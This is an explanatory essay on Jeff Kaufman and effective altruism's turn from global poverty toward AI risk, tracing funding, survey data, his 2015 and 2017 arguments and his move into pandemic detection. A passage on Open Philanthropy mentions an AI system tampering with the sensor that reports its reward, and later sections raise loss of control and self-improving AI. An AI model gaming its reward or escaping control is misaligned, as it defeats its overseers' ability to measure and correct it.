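# Jeff Kaufman on effective altruism's shift toward AI risk and longtermism

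## What shifted in effective altruism, and who is Jeff Kaufman?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who try to find out which uses of money and time help others most, and then act on what they find. It took shape between about 2008 and 2012, largely in Oxford and on a few internet forums. In its first years, outsiders knew it mainly for advising people to give to the charities that fight poverty and disease most cheaply. Since then, much of the movement's attention and a growing part of its money have gone to AI risk, the risk that very capable AI systems cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer in Boston, has been involved throughout. In 2015 he argued for prioritizing global poverty over AI risk, but ten years later most of his donations went to AI work.

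### Bednets or AI safety

Effective altruism starts from a moral argument the philosopher Peter Singer made in 1972. If you see a child drowning in a shallow pond, you ought to wade in, even though it muddies your clothes. Singer argued that people in rich countries are in nearly the same position toward strangers dying of poverty abroad. Effective altruists added that donors should compare charities, since one can do far more than another with the same money. Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way*, an essay warm about the movement's beginnings but hostile to its later direction, gives the usual figures. An anti-malarial bednet costs around $2. GiveWell, a charity evaluator that recommends and funds cost-effective programmes, mostly in global health, estimates that $5,000 to the Malaria Consortium could save a life. Saving a life in the United States or Britain costs about 180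 times as much as in the poorest countries.

Cause prioritization applies the same kind of comparison to whole problem areas, such as malaria or AI risk, to decide where more effort does the most good. Effective altruists usually ask how much is at stake, how little money and effort the problem already receives (its neglectedness), and whether extra work would achieve anything (its tractability). After picking a cause, a person can take a well-paid job and donate much of the pay (earning to give) or work on the problem themselves (direct work).

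Two more ideas weigh against prioritising malaria. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time, on the grounds that the people who could live in that future vastly outnumber everyone alive today. In a 2003 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that a hundred trillion potential lives are lost for each second of delay in settling the reachable universe. He concluded that anyone who wants to maximise total welfare should care less about how soon humanity settles it than about making sure that it does.

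A malaria charity can save about one life with $5,000, and somebody can check the results. A photograph in GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* (2026) shows a surveyor in Uganda walking from house to house to see whether families still have and use their nets. Such checks provide a feedback loop, a way to learn from results whether the work is helping and correct mistakes. Spent on AI safety research, the same $5,000 buys a little of somebody's time on a danger that may never arrive. To use invented numbers, if $1 billion of such research lowered the chance of human extinction by one in ten thousand, it would save 800,000 of the eight billion people alive today in expectation. That is $1,250 per life, less than the malaria charity needs. If the research lowered the chance by only one in a million, it would cost $125,000 per life, far more than the malaria charity. Nobody has measured which of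 those figures is closer. Counting future people would increase the expected benefit of AI safety research, perhaps enormously, but a person can favour it without being a longtermist, since this calculation includes only people alive now.

### From 2009 to 2025

Both causes had followers early on, in different places. Anthis, in *Some Early History of Effective Altruism*, traces the movement to four communities:

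- the Singularity Institute and the forum LessWrong, the circle of the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky;
- GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna;
- Felicifia, a discussion forum for utilitarians;
- two organisations around the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord: Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income, and 80,000 Hours, which advises on careers.

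Poverty was early effective altruism's most visible cause. When the first 30 people joined Giving What We Can in November 2009, it dealt only with global poverty, which is why Kaufman (2023), in *When Did EA Start?*, does not fully count it as the beginning of EA. But by 2012, MacAskill was writing that new effective altruists tend to start with poverty or animal suffering and "often are convinced by the arguments for existential risk mitigation". Gleiberman (2023) later used this line critically in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’*.

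The first big institutional move came in 2016, when Open Philanthropy announced that AI risk would be a major priority. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell and gives away mostly Moskovitz and Tuna's money, had made its first longtermist grant only the year before. Holden Karnofsky, who had co-founded GiveWell, saw at least a 10% chance that the next 20 years would bring "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He thought the problem was badly neglected, especially by philanthropists. His biggest reservation had long been tractability, since work on a technology that might be a century away could easily be wasted, but talking to researchers about open technical problems had changed his mind. One such problem is that a system trained to maximise a reward signal might learn to tamper with the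 sensor that reports the reward. Open Philanthropy at first committed senior staff time more than money, and Karnofsky called much of his own reasoning highly debatable.

80,000 Hours also put AI at the top of its list of pressing problems in 2016, while continuing to advise on many others. 80,000 Hours (2025) later announced that it would focus its proactive effort on helping people work on the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most mental work, which it thought companies might build by 2030. Older articles on other causes would stay online, but new ones would have to meet a much higher bar. One reader objected that newer projects could not replace a careers service that had built up trust over thirteen years, and asked for the AI work to go ahead under a separate name. Staff replied that the real decision was what to do with the people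 and website they already had.

In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (October 2025), MacAskill reports that AI safety groups are often displacing EA groups on university campuses. Some people he meets regard EA as a "legacy movement" that can fade away, and others want it to return to global health and animal welfare. MacAskill instead proposes that EA take on the whole transition to a world with AGI while continuing its work on global health and animals. This would include questions that AI safety researchers mostly don't work on, such as the welfare of digital minds and the use of AI to seize power.

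### How far money and opinion moved

Funding shifted later than discussion did. Six years after Open Philanthropy's announcement, *Historical EA funding data* (2022), a tally of public grant records, put total grants since 2012 at $2.6 billion, with about 63% going to global health.

The shift toward AI has sped up recently. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, and its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that its commitments to AI safety doubled in 2025 and are on course to roughly triple in 2026. Surprisingly, in July 2026 the funder also raised its commitment to GiveWell's recommendations for the year from $175 million to $1 billion, as its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) explains.

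| Coefficient Giving's commitments | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168M | $351M | on track for over $1B |
| Biosecurity | $30M | $65M | over $150M so far |
| GiveWell's recommendations | $100M | $100M | $1B |

The last row excludes the funder's other global health grants. Coefficient Giving also calls the GiveWell increase a one-off surge, so 2026 may be a peak.

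In *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, a memo written for Giving What We Can, Moore (2026) counts more than 70 organisations that raise or direct money along EA lines. Together they moved about $1.2 billion in 2024 and $2 billion in 2025. Roughly half of the 2025 money went to global health and 30% to reducing catastrophic risks, up from 20% a year earlier. Among smaller donors, excluding Coefficient Giving, the catastrophic-risk share fell from about 20% to about 10%. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that the overall increase was mostly due to Coefficient Giving, a very large funder.

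GiveWell's own accounts fit that. It raised $616 million in its 2025 year, up 49%, including $516 million from individual donors. It expects the programmes it funded that year to save about 86,000 lives. Growth has not been smooth, since the $595 million GiveWell raised in 2021 was worth more after inflation than the 2025 total. Still, there is no sign that AI is taking money away from global health work such as bednets. *Historical EA funding data* (2025) updated the earlier tally. Its author first concluded that AI and other longtermist priorities were squeezing global health, but withdrew that conclusion after readers supplied missing data. In July 2026, GiveWell (2026) reported that it had committed over $400 million by the middle of the year, nearly as much as in all of 2025.

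AI is part of the reason for the health funding. Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, expects the AI boom to bring a surge of new philanthropy, and Coefficient Giving wants health charities to grow now so that they can absorb it. It adds that, if all goes well, AI could make the world rich enough to need less of this giving later. Both are arguments for buying bed nets sooner, but both are forecasts, and the first depends on what Coefficient Giving calls "extremely volatile assets".

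Opinion inside the movement shifted more than funding did. In 2015, the first EA Survey to ask about causes found a clear lead for global poverty. In the 2024 survey it was level with AI risk, which 35% of respondents called a top priority, compared with 30% for global health and poverty. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* found that priorities varied more with how involved people were than with anything else about them. Highly engaged respondents wanted 39% of resources to go to longtermist causes and 30% to helping people in the near term, while less engaged respondents wanted 30% and 46%. A newcomer who gives to malaria charities is therefore likely to encounter different priorities at a conference.

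Agreement with longtermism fell very slightly between 2022 and 2024, while AI risk kept rising as a priority. People who rate AI risk highly still tend to favour longtermist causes, but forecasts that AGI will arrive sooner give people a reason to worry about AI that does not depend on the far future.

### Mission drift, or there from the start?

Quillette complains that EA abandoned what made it good, demanding hard evidence from a bednet charity and then accepting conjecture about AI. It argues that people who fund work on existential risk cannot be held to account because they have few measures of success, and that their reasoning gives them no point at which to stop because even a tiny chance of extinction can outweigh any present sacrifice. Some members felt the change too. *EA and Global Poverty. Let's Gather Evidence* (Young, 2022) started a discussion in which one member described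 coming to EA through global health, drifting away, and returning for an online conference in 2020. People whose profiles mentioned global health told him they were now switching to AI. Such impressions can mislead, however. The same thread contains a correction to a widely shared tweet about a Boston conference, pointing out that the programme had five talks on global health, six on animal welfare, and four talks and a panel on AI.

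Gleiberman thinks "drift" is the wrong word. She spent four years reading the movement's public writing, analysed 4,836 documents, and found that EA had always operated on two levels, with global poverty for the public and new recruits, and AI and existential risk for the core. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* treats this as deceit. Luke Muehlhauser, who has worked on AI at Open Philanthropy for years, agrees about the chronology without alleging deceit. Replying to Kaufman's history, he called the story of a recent pivot to longtermism mostly wrong, since the long-term future was already a major theme at the first EA Summit in 2013.

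It seems beyond dispute that existential risk was part of EA early on, but the claim that poverty was mainly a recruiting device is much weaker. Gleiberman writes that EA "is not primarily concerned with" aid effectiveness or donations to relieve poverty, yet when she wrote, well over half of the movement's recorded grants, more than a billion dollars, had gone to global health. People rarely spend that much on a cause they care about mainly as a way to recruit. Her evidence also comes from open forums, where anyone could read the discussions of strategy. It does show leaders choosing what to present first to newcomers, which is fair to criticise.

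The drift complaint survives only in a narrower form, which Matthew Dahlhausen gave in the same discussion. He wrote that nobody denies longtermist concerns were there early; the objection is that they went from roughly equal with other causes to dominating the funding and the introductory material. He was right about attention, and the survey and 80,000 Hours have since moved further in that direction, but he overstated the change in funding, at least for the movement as a whole.

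Kaufman offered a plainer explanation in that thread. He thought many people had always agreed that future people matter but only later began to see workable ways to help them. He added that he might just be projecting from his own path, which he dated "2011, 2018, 2022".

### Jeff Kaufman

Kaufman has donated since 2008 and was blogging about the movement by March 2012, when its members were still discussing what to call it. He worked as a software engineer at Google and earned to give until 2022. According to his forum profile, he now leads the Nucleic Acid Observatory, a project at the nonprofit SecureBio that sequences samples such as wastewater to detect new pandemics early, and sits on the board of Giving What We Can. He and his wife, Julia Wise, publish their income and donations for every year. "Since we're advocating this, we want to be transparent", he explains in *Donations*. The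 record runs from his first jobs to 2025, when the couple drew on savings to give away 81% of a year's income. *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* (Kaufman 2026) explains that they did this because they believed the window for influencing AI was closing. Kaufman wrote down his reasons as he went, including some he later gave up, whereas most accounts of EA's shift were written in hindsight and from one side of the dispute. Readers can also use his donation figures to check whether he acted on those reasons.

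## Why did Kaufman put global poverty ahead of AI risk?

Kaufman made his fullest case for global poverty in August 2015, at an Effective Altruism Global conference. He had expected to sit on a panel, and learned about two hours beforehand that the organisers wanted a talk. Afterwards he posted a text version, *Why Global Poverty?* (2015), which he thought was probably closer to his views than what he had said on stage. Matthews, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, remembers thinking of the movement as "the bednets and cage-free commitments people" when he went to an EA Global that year as a journalist, and being taken aback by how much of the discussion was already about AI risk.

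### What a life costs

Kaufman began by comparing the cost of saving lives and improving health in rich and poor countries. Britain's National Health Service will pay for a new treatment if it gives someone a year of healthy life for less than about $50,000. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) will make power plants spend up to $9.1 million on cleaner equipment for each death prevented, and two other US agencies use limits of $7.9 million and $9.4 million. For poor countries, Kaufman used GiveWell's estimates at the time, which were about $2,300 to save a life with bednets and about $75 for a healthy year through deworming, which means giving schoolchildren tablets against intestinal parasites. The EPA's limit per life is nearly 4,000 times the bednet figure. Kaufman attributed this gap to rich countries having bought the cheap health measures long ago, while poor countries have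 too little money to fund even those.

Kaufman's rich-country figures don't fit together well. At $50,000 a year, a $9 million life would have to last 180 years, and he wrote in a footnote that he didn't know why the figures disagreed. The discrepancy makes little difference when the gap between rich and poor countries is a factor of hundreds or thousands.

Saving a life now costs more than it did when he gave his talk. Based on 2021 figures, GiveWell estimates that its top charities can save a life for roughly $3,500 to $5,500, about one and a half to two and a half times the 2015 cost of saving one with bednets. Even at $5,500 per life, the $9.1 million that the EPA would spend to save one person could save more than 1,600.

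Hoffman argued in *A drowning child is hard to find* that too few people die of cheaply preventable diseases to support the claim that people in rich countries must give away much of their income. Kaufman's reply, *There's Lots More To Do* (2019), starts from the simplest programme, handing cash to poor people. Giving $1,000 to each of the world's billion poorest would cost $1 trillion, far more than the foundations have. He also objected that Hoffman counted only deaths that could be averted for up to $5,000 each. Kaufman thought a well-off effective altruist could reasonably stop giving when the cost per death averted was somewhere nearer $100,000.

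That strengthens the case for giving, because donors would still have something useful to fund after the cheapest programmes had all the money they could use. It doesn't strengthen the case for global health over AI. By then Kaufman was listing attempts "to keep us from killing ourselves off" among the things Hoffman had left out, and a donor willing to spend up to $100,000 per life saved can fund far more speculative projects than one whose limit is $5,000.

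### Asteroids, AI and the wrong theorems

In 2015, Kaufman told his audience that work on global poverty had to be better than everything else they could be doing, so the low cost of saving a life was not enough to settle the matter. He named existential risk, animal suffering and movement building as the main alternatives.

He placed existential risks along a continuum, with asteroids at one end. Scientists understand them fairly well and are cataloguing the ones that might hit Earth, and governments fund the work reasonably well, so another donation probably changes little. At the other end he put an AI "that destroys us through its indifference". Few people worked on that risk and it had little funding, and this neglect counted in its favor as a cause. But he raised a doubt about working on it: "how do you know if you're making progress?"

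People who buy things for themselves soon notice when something is wrong, and they can complain or shop elsewhere. Charity lacks that check. If a donor pays for goods that never reach a village, the villagers may not know they were promised anything, and the donor may never find out. Kaufman wanted feedback loops "where we only think we're helping if we're actually helping", and he thought aid organisations could create them by involving the people they serve, giving cash so that recipients choose for themselves, or running experiments.

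Kaufman saw no similar fix for AI. Suppose researchers decide which properties a safe AI would need and which theorems would help someone build it. They prove the theorems, and other mathematicians admire the work. A referee can check whether the proofs are valid, but nobody can check whether they will make a future AI safer, so the researchers have no way to find out if they chose the wrong theorems. In Kaufman's words, "Everything will still seem like it's going well."

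This describes one kind of safety research. Two years later, Kaufman described his 2015 objection as being about "mathematical-style" work, and said this was the only technical approach he had seen anyone set out before 2017. That work was done mainly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. The objection was sound for that kind of work, but in 2015 he used it against AI risk as a whole.

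Kaufman did allow that somewhere between asteroids and AI there might be a risk that donors could make measurable progress on and that governments overlooked, perhaps because future generations don't vote. He knew of no good candidate and asked anyone who did to find him after the talk.

Kaufman was less critical of work on animal suffering. Feedback is possible in that work, and a donor in a rich country can help a great deal, so the choice between it and global poverty depends mostly on how much one values animals compared with people. Kaufman thought humans matter much more. As a tiebreaker, he added that a child without parasites will grow up to earn more and help others, which a pig spared from a factory farm won't do. He called this very speculative and gave it little weight.

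Kaufman supported movement building outright, because more effective altruists would mean more money and thought for every cause. But he doubted that a movement built only to grow could later turn itself into one built to help, so he tried to divide his own efforts 50-50 between growth and doing good now. His donation record shows how closely his giving followed that split. The split is also in tension with what he had just said about AI. He conceded that feedback on movement building is "somewhat limited", because it's hard to tell what made someone become an effective altruist, but he still aimed to give it half his effort.

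### Must a cause show results first?

*On 'Why Global Poverty?' and Arguments from Unobservable Impacts*, a reply that had appeared on LessWrong by February 2016, splits Kaufman's question about progress into two. The first is whether donors can observe what their money does about existential risk and correct course. The critic agrees that they can't, at least not as in an experiment, since humanity gets one chance to build a superintelligence safely. The second is whether donors can have any confidence in their effect without observing it. The critic thinks they can, by reasoning carefully, and that altruists do this all the time. The founders of the Against Malaria Foundation, for example, chose bednets before they had seen their own distributions work.

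That example is weaker than it looks. When the foundation started in the mid-2000s, randomised trials in Africa had already shown that treated nets reduce child deaths. Its founders took a risk, but they could learn whether families were getting and using the nets, and so find out if they were wrong.

The critic's main analogy has a similar problem. You are driving down an empty road and see a man with a flat tyre, which you know how to fix. Further on, somebody is lying motionless and may be dying or perfectly fine. The critic argues that you would surely go to the person on the ground, even without medical training. Most people would, but partly because walking over is a quick way to learn more. Kaufman's complaint about AI was that nobody could check in this way. Bednets are also a poor match for the tyre, since they save lives.

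The reply is stronger on how much a lack of feedback should count. Lack of feedback is a reason to expect less from a donation, but some causes are important enough to support anyway. In the invented case, $1 billion of AI safety research saves lives at $1,250 each. If that figure holds only when the researchers have picked the right problem, and the chance of that is one in ten, the expected cost rises to $12,500 per life, far above the $2,300 for bednets in 2015. The research is cheaper than bednets if the chance is better than about 54%. Someone who also counts future generations would accept a much lower chance.

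Global health involves bets too. GiveWell warns that deworming might have a huge impact or close to none, and it assesses deworming charities by averaging over those possibilities. One of the two bargains in Kaufman's talk was therefore a long shot. But people can check this kind of long shot. In 2011 GiveWell examined a published deworming estimate and found errors that had put it off by a factor of about 100. If experts can be that wrong about deworming, estimates about AI deserve much less trust, and it is less clear who would catch the mistakes in them.

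Kaufman's argument therefore supports preferring, within a cause, work in which people can discover their mistakes. A cause doesn't have to show results before anyone may choose it, and Kaufman never quite said that it did. The critic's closing suggestion fits that preference well, since it was that people who don't know how to judge work on existential risk should consider studying that question first.

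### The summer of 2017

Kaufman did something close to that two years later. He had friends who thought AI risk should be a top priority and friends in machine learning (ML) who didn't, and he wanted to know why they disagreed. In *Looking into AI Risk* (June 2017), he described two possible outcomes of his inquiry. If he still thought AI risk was a poor place to work, he might persuade others, at a time when 80,000 Hours was steering many people into the field. If he changed his mind, he might persuade some of his ML friends, and should consider working on AI risk himself, which was practical because he was between jobs.

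His reading list included Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, essays by Yudkowsky, Christiano and Karnofsky, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on the failures of ordinary learning systems. Nearly everything on it came from people who were worried. His first list had only one sceptical piece, an essay by Maciej Ceglowski, so he asked readers for more, preferably by ML experts. A week later, in the opening post of his *Superintelligence Risk Project* (July 2017), he extended the plan to about a month and said he had applied for a grant. By then he had read two-thirds of the suggested pieces but nearly all of the material by word count, mostly because *Superintelligence* is very long.

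He also talked to people on both sides. In his acknowledgements he thanks fifteen by name, including Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI; Paul Christiano, who worked on making AI systems do what people want; Daniel Dewey, who handled AI grants at Open Philanthropy; and Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University. Several others spoke anonymously.

Kaufman reported in his first *Superintelligence Risk Project Update* (2017) that most ML researchers thought AGI was too far off for anyone to tell what it would be like or make progress on its risks. He guessed that the researchers who thought useful work was already possible disagreed only because they expected AGI sooner. A week later, he reported in *Superintelligence Risk Project Update II* (2017) that this guess was wrong.

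In his conclusion to the project, published in September 2017, Kaufman was "not convinced that AI risk should be highly prioritized", but also not convinced that it shouldn't be. He accepted that there was a real underlying problem, which Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, had described in terms of optimisation. If a system's goal depends on only some of the things it can change, it will often push the others to extremes. A van programmed only to minimise delivery time would drive as fast as it could, regardless of the effect on pedestrians. Kaufman was unsure how soon this problem would matter and what anyone could usefully do about it.

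The biggest obstacle was how much the experts disagreed. Some of the people Kaufman spoke to thought superintelligence was overwhelmingly likely to go badly, and others overwhelmingly likely to go well. They also disagreed about how capable current systems were, and confidently asserted things that their colleagues found absurd. He thought it was possible to understand these questions better, but only with much deeper knowledge of ML than he had.

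Kaufman was less torn about MIRI's theoretical work. MIRI's defenders argued that somebody has to understand how an advanced AI should reason before anyone builds one, because even small design mistakes could be catastrophic and we won't be able to correct the system once it is capable enough. Most of the ML researchers he talked to doubted that theory could make progress without real systems to test it on. Littman argued, much as Kaufman had in 2015, that the work probably wasn't progress, since nobody could tell whether it was. Kaufman agreed, partly because his experience with academic computer science papers had left him sceptical that theory advances engineering.

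Amodei had a better answer to the 2015 objection than the LessWrong critic did. He wanted safety researchers to work on problems in present-day systems that were worth solving for their own sake. His group had recently trained systems by asking people which of two short video clips was better. A second model learned to predict those judgements, so the system needed human help only when it was most unsure. Researchers can see when a method like this fails. In *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), Kaufman reported the view that such work has "an empirical feedback loop" and noted how well it matched his own earlier thinking. The answer is still incomplete, because a method that works on a weak system might fail on a much stronger one.

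The feedback argument no longer covered the whole field, so timing became the main reason for caution. Making current systems understandable and controllable was directly useful if AGI was near, but if it was far off, much of the work would be easier later, with better tools and less danger of solving the wrong problem. Kaufman thought AGI was "still pretty far" away, in both time and technical work. He therefore valued safety work at that point mostly for building up a field, so that trained researchers would be ready when needed and ML as a whole would be less likely to dismiss safety as something for outsiders. For this reason he favoured slow, consistent growth, with the people best suited to the work going into it.

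This position would be reasonable if Kaufman could trust his own estimate of when AGI will arrive, but he had just explained that he shouldn't trust it much, because the experts disagreed so widely and he couldn't tell who was right. Given that uncertainty, even a modest chance that AGI was near would have justified growing the field faster, since starting too late could do far more harm than starting too early. He did mention that AI might become very capable without much warning, but concluded only that some people should always be working on safety.

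Later events have weakened Kaufman's case on timing. His *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (November 2026) cites a forecast that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design ever better AI systems, will begin in 2027, ten years after he recommended slow growth. Expert opinion has also shifted. More than half of the AI researchers in a survey reported by Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Christiano, whom Kaufman consulted in 2017, now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI "in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

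Kaufman wrote little about AI risk for years after the project. His index of posts on the subject lists twelve from the summer of 2017 and then none until November 2024, although he had retracted his 2015 position by 2022. He later returned to the project in *Reviewing my 2017 AI Risk Project*. By December 2026, he was warning in *Why I'm Scared About AI* that "we may have very little time left to influence the future".

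## What changed his mind about existential risk, and why did he leave Google?

On 1 June 2022, Kaufman reposted the existential risk part of his 2015 talk in *Revisiting "Why Global Poverty"*, with new comments between the paragraphs. "I'm not happy with my treatment of existential risk", he wrote. He had given notice at Google a week earlier and would choose a job in pandemic detection three days later, so he was hardly neutral about his old argument.

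### What he took back

In 2015 Kaufman had assumed that governments look after the risks scientists understand well, such as asteroids. By 2022 he was "far more skeptical". A country that prevents a global catastrophe pays the full cost while much of the benefit goes to people elsewhere, so every country has a reason to spend too little. He had also watched governments respond to the pandemic. This changes his 2015 view considerably, because if governments neglect even well-understood risks, there may be some where extra help still matters and people can tell whether they are making progress.

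He also repeated that his objection to AI safety had been "primarily criticism of MIRI's approach", and said that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which came out about a year after the talk, had an enormous impact on the field. But he had already seen and liked this more empirical kind of work when he ended his 2017 project undecided, so it can't be the main reason he changed his mind.

His biggest retraction was about the middle ground between asteroids and AI. He had told the audience he knew of no good candidates there, but he now commented, "I think this was mostly wrong."

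### Phase 1 and Phase 2

Kaufman explained the mistake using a distinction from Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher in Oxford. *Longtermist EA needs more Phase 2 work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2022) divides doing good into Phase 1, when people gather resources and work out what to do, and Phase 2, when they use the resources to do it. The test for Phase 2 is whether the effects would still be good for the world if the whole community disappeared. Handing out bednets passes this test, but recruiting more effective altruists does not. Kaufman's examples of Phase 1 were exploring what might be good to do, evaluating particular options and building capacity. His examples of Phase 2 were distributing bednets, detecting outbreaks and preventing people from illicitly making hazardous DNA.

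Kaufman still worried, as he had in 2015, about a movement that only ever prepares. His mistake had been to treat the shortage of good options in existential risk as a reason to work on something else. He now wrote that finding those options "was itself a strong candidate" for Phase 1 work, and would probably have led to Phase 2 work better than anything in global poverty. His LessWrong critic had ended with a similar suggestion six years earlier.

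Meanwhile, other people had done some of that searching. Kaufman pointed to *Concrete Biosecurity Projects*, a list by Andrew Snyder-Beattie and Ethan Alley. Snyder-Beattie leads biosecurity grantmaking at what is now Coefficient Giving, and Alley was then head of the vaccine startup Alvea. The first item on the list was a centre for detecting pandemics early. In *Transcript*, the text of a conference talk, Kaufman (2026) remembers reading it and thinking that some people really ought to work on that.

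A list of promising projects doesn't show that they do more good than bednets, and in 2022 few people were carrying out such projects. Cotton-Barratt guessed that less than 10% of longtermist effort was Phase 2. When a reader asked for evidence, he went through nine months of Open Philanthropy's grants. He found 24 that were clearly longtermist and counted only one of them as unambiguously Phase 2. He classed almost all AI alignment research as Phase 1, because it mostly helps later researchers decide what to look into. Some AI researchers replied that their work was already Phase 2.

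Another commenter, Aaron Scher, objected that implementation matters only for its impact. He thought preparation was nearly always the better investment in AI. Cotton-Barratt answered that some Phase 2 work "guarantees EA isn't a Ponzi scheme". Both points seem right, but Cotton-Barratt's was closer to Kaufman's old worry about a movement built only to grow.

### Should donors switch too?

Kaufman decided that existential risk probably contained better projects than global poverty, but when he asked whether donors should move their money there, he answered "Weirdly, not really!" As far as he could tell, the solid longtermist Phase 2 projects had enough money and were held back by a lack of people and by how fast they could grow. He thought people who had been earning money to donate and were leaving their jobs would probably do more good working on existential risk than on poverty, if the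 work suited them.

These two pieces of advice are compatible. Suppose a project has the budget for ten engineers but has found only seven. An eighth engineer would get something built, but another $100,000 would sit in the project's bank account when it could buy bednets instead. So a donor could be right to keep funding malaria work, and a colleague could be right to leave and join the project.

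This only works if money is a poor way to get more people. If higher pay would attract the eighth engineer, the donor can help after all. Kaufman thought extra money had become hard to turn into good work, and he had tried to quantify this in *Increasing Demandingness in EA*, which he wrote in April 2022 while looking for a new job. He imagined persuading one person who gives 10% of their income to work on one of 80,000 Hours' priority problems, but discouraging some other donors from giving at all, and asked how many donors would be worth losing.

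| Year | Donors worth losing for one worker |
|---|---|
| 2012 | about 3 |
| 2015 | about 30 |
| 2022 | about 300 |

The 2022 figure comes from guesses that such a worker was worth about $3 million a year and a typical 10% donor about $10,000. A reader thought $3 million was too high and cited a published range of $400,000 to $4 million. At the bottom of that range, one worker would still be worth as much as 40 donors.

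The numbers worried Kaufman because effective altruists had long told people that giving 10% was doing their part. That is hard to keep saying while also telling them that changing careers would do 300 times as much good. The movement had become less demanding for people who already planned to work in it, since pay had risen and there was less pressure to be frugal, but it now seemed to ask ordinary donors to devote their careers to it. Kaufman wanted to encourage the people who would thrive in such careers without driving away the rest, but admitted, "I don't see how to solve it."

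A popular reply under *Increasing Demandingness in EA* disputed that the movement lacked people. The commenter wrote that it had more people than it knew what to do with, and that most of them could never become good AI safety researchers. Donating was still the best option for them, the commenter argued, and talk of careers gave them the message that they couldn't contribute at all. That seems right, and it means Kaufman's career advice applies only to people with the scarce skills. Michael Townsend, who worked at Giving What We Can, expected giving to draw more people into direct work than it would keep out.

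The cryptocurrency exchange FTX then went bankrupt in November 2022, and the movement lost one of its largest donors. In October 2023 Kaufman wrote in *My Mid-Career Transition into Biosecurity* (2023) that earning to give had become more valuable again and that organisations found it harder to stay funded. He still thought his own move had been right but said this wouldn't be true for everyone. He advised people to apply for a job and ask the organisation whether it would rather have their time or their donations. His earlier advice to donors also needed revising. He had seen little reason to move money out of global poverty because longtermist projects already had enough, but many no longer did.

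### Leaving Google

Kaufman first worked at Google from April 2012 to January 2017, mostly on software that makes web pages load faster. Around 2016 he came to think he could do more good through direct work than through donations. He left for Wave, a mobile-money company whose founders had been guided by effective altruist ideas, but Wave laid him off after about six months.

He also thought about pandemics that year. In a video interview, *Jeff Kaufman* (2026), he says he was already reasonably convinced that people were very vulnerable to them, but after talking to some people he concluded that a software engineer couldn't do much about it. In September 2017 he went back to Google to earn to give, because he had found nothing else that suited him. He was therefore worried about at least one existential risk years before he publicly retracted his 2015 argument, but he hadn't found a job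 in which he could help reduce it.

In *Leaving Google, Joining the Nucleic Acid Observatory*, Kaufman (2022) gives three reasons for leaving Google. Effective altruism had much more money, so his donations mattered less. Several areas of existential risk now had decent feedback loops, and he was especially enthusiastic about concrete projects against pandemics. He had also found a job in one of those areas that used his skills and let him work with colleagues in Boston.

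He made the decision in about two months:

- **Late March 2022:** A weekend with friends in the movement gets him thinking about direct work again. One of them, who works at 80,000 Hours, suggests biosecurity. On 31 March he writes that with so much money available he is "back to thinking about doing something other than earning to give".
- **April and May:** He asks people in the field for advice, reads, and talks seriously with three groups: the NAO, Alvea, and SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA.
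- **24 May:** He gives notice at Google without having chosen between them.
- **4 June:** He chooses the NAO, and starts there on 13 June.

Feedback loops explain why he was willing to work on existential risk, but not why he chose pandemics over AI, where he had seen empirical work in 2017. When a reader asked about this in 2023, Kaufman replied that biosecurity was a better fit for working in person in Boston, that parts of it were also very computational, and that effective altruists had seemed to be overinvesting in AI relative to biology. He had not taken a biology class since ninth grade. He picked the NAO because he thought it had good people working on a very important problem, but was too academic and lacked experience building things quickly.

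### Finding one case of measles

The NAO was set up to catch "stealth" pandemics, in which people can spread an infection long before they feel ill, as they can with HIV. Doctors would notice such a pandemic late, because they usually discover a new disease when patients turn up with unusual symptoms. The NAO collects wastewater, which everyone in a city contributes to, and nasal swabs, which are better samples but come from fewer people. It sequences whatever genetic material is in a sample, rather than testing for a virus chosen in advance, and uses software to search for anything that looks engineered or is becoming more common.

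The mathematicians in Kaufman's 2015 example would never find out that they had proved the wrong theorems, but people who build a detection system can test it on diseases that doctors are already tracking. CIDRAP's *Detection of a single measles infection using untargeted ultra-deep metagenomic sequencing* describes a case in which researchers in a network that includes the NAO's team found measles in wastewater taken in the Chicago area on 14 September 2025. The system was sensitive enough to detect one infected person. The virus closely matched a sample from a sick child, the only confirmed case among the more than one million people the treatment plant served. But the analysis wasn't ready until 3 October, too late to warn anyone, as the health department had already confirmed the child's infection in September.

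The researchers could see that delay and work to shorten it. By March 2026, when the NAO had become SecureBio Detection, SecureBio (2026) reported that the network had once gone from sample to warning in seven days, and saw a way to reach three with enough investment. Lungfish (2026), a group that shares wastewater data with health departments, says it found measles in two states before anyone had reported a case there. SecureBio also notes that its own 21 measles detections aren't enough to establish how sensitive the system is, because it would also need to know how often the system missed measles that was present.

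This feedback is much better than what Kaufman thought AI theorists had in 2015, but it covers only part of what he wants to know. It can show that the detection system works, but not how likely a stealth pandemic is. Such a pandemic would also differ from measles, and nobody can rehearse with a real one. Even a timely warning helps only if somebody acts on it. The Center for Health Security (2026) warns that the technology could become "an expensive data generator" unless health agencies prepare their decisions and responses alongside it.

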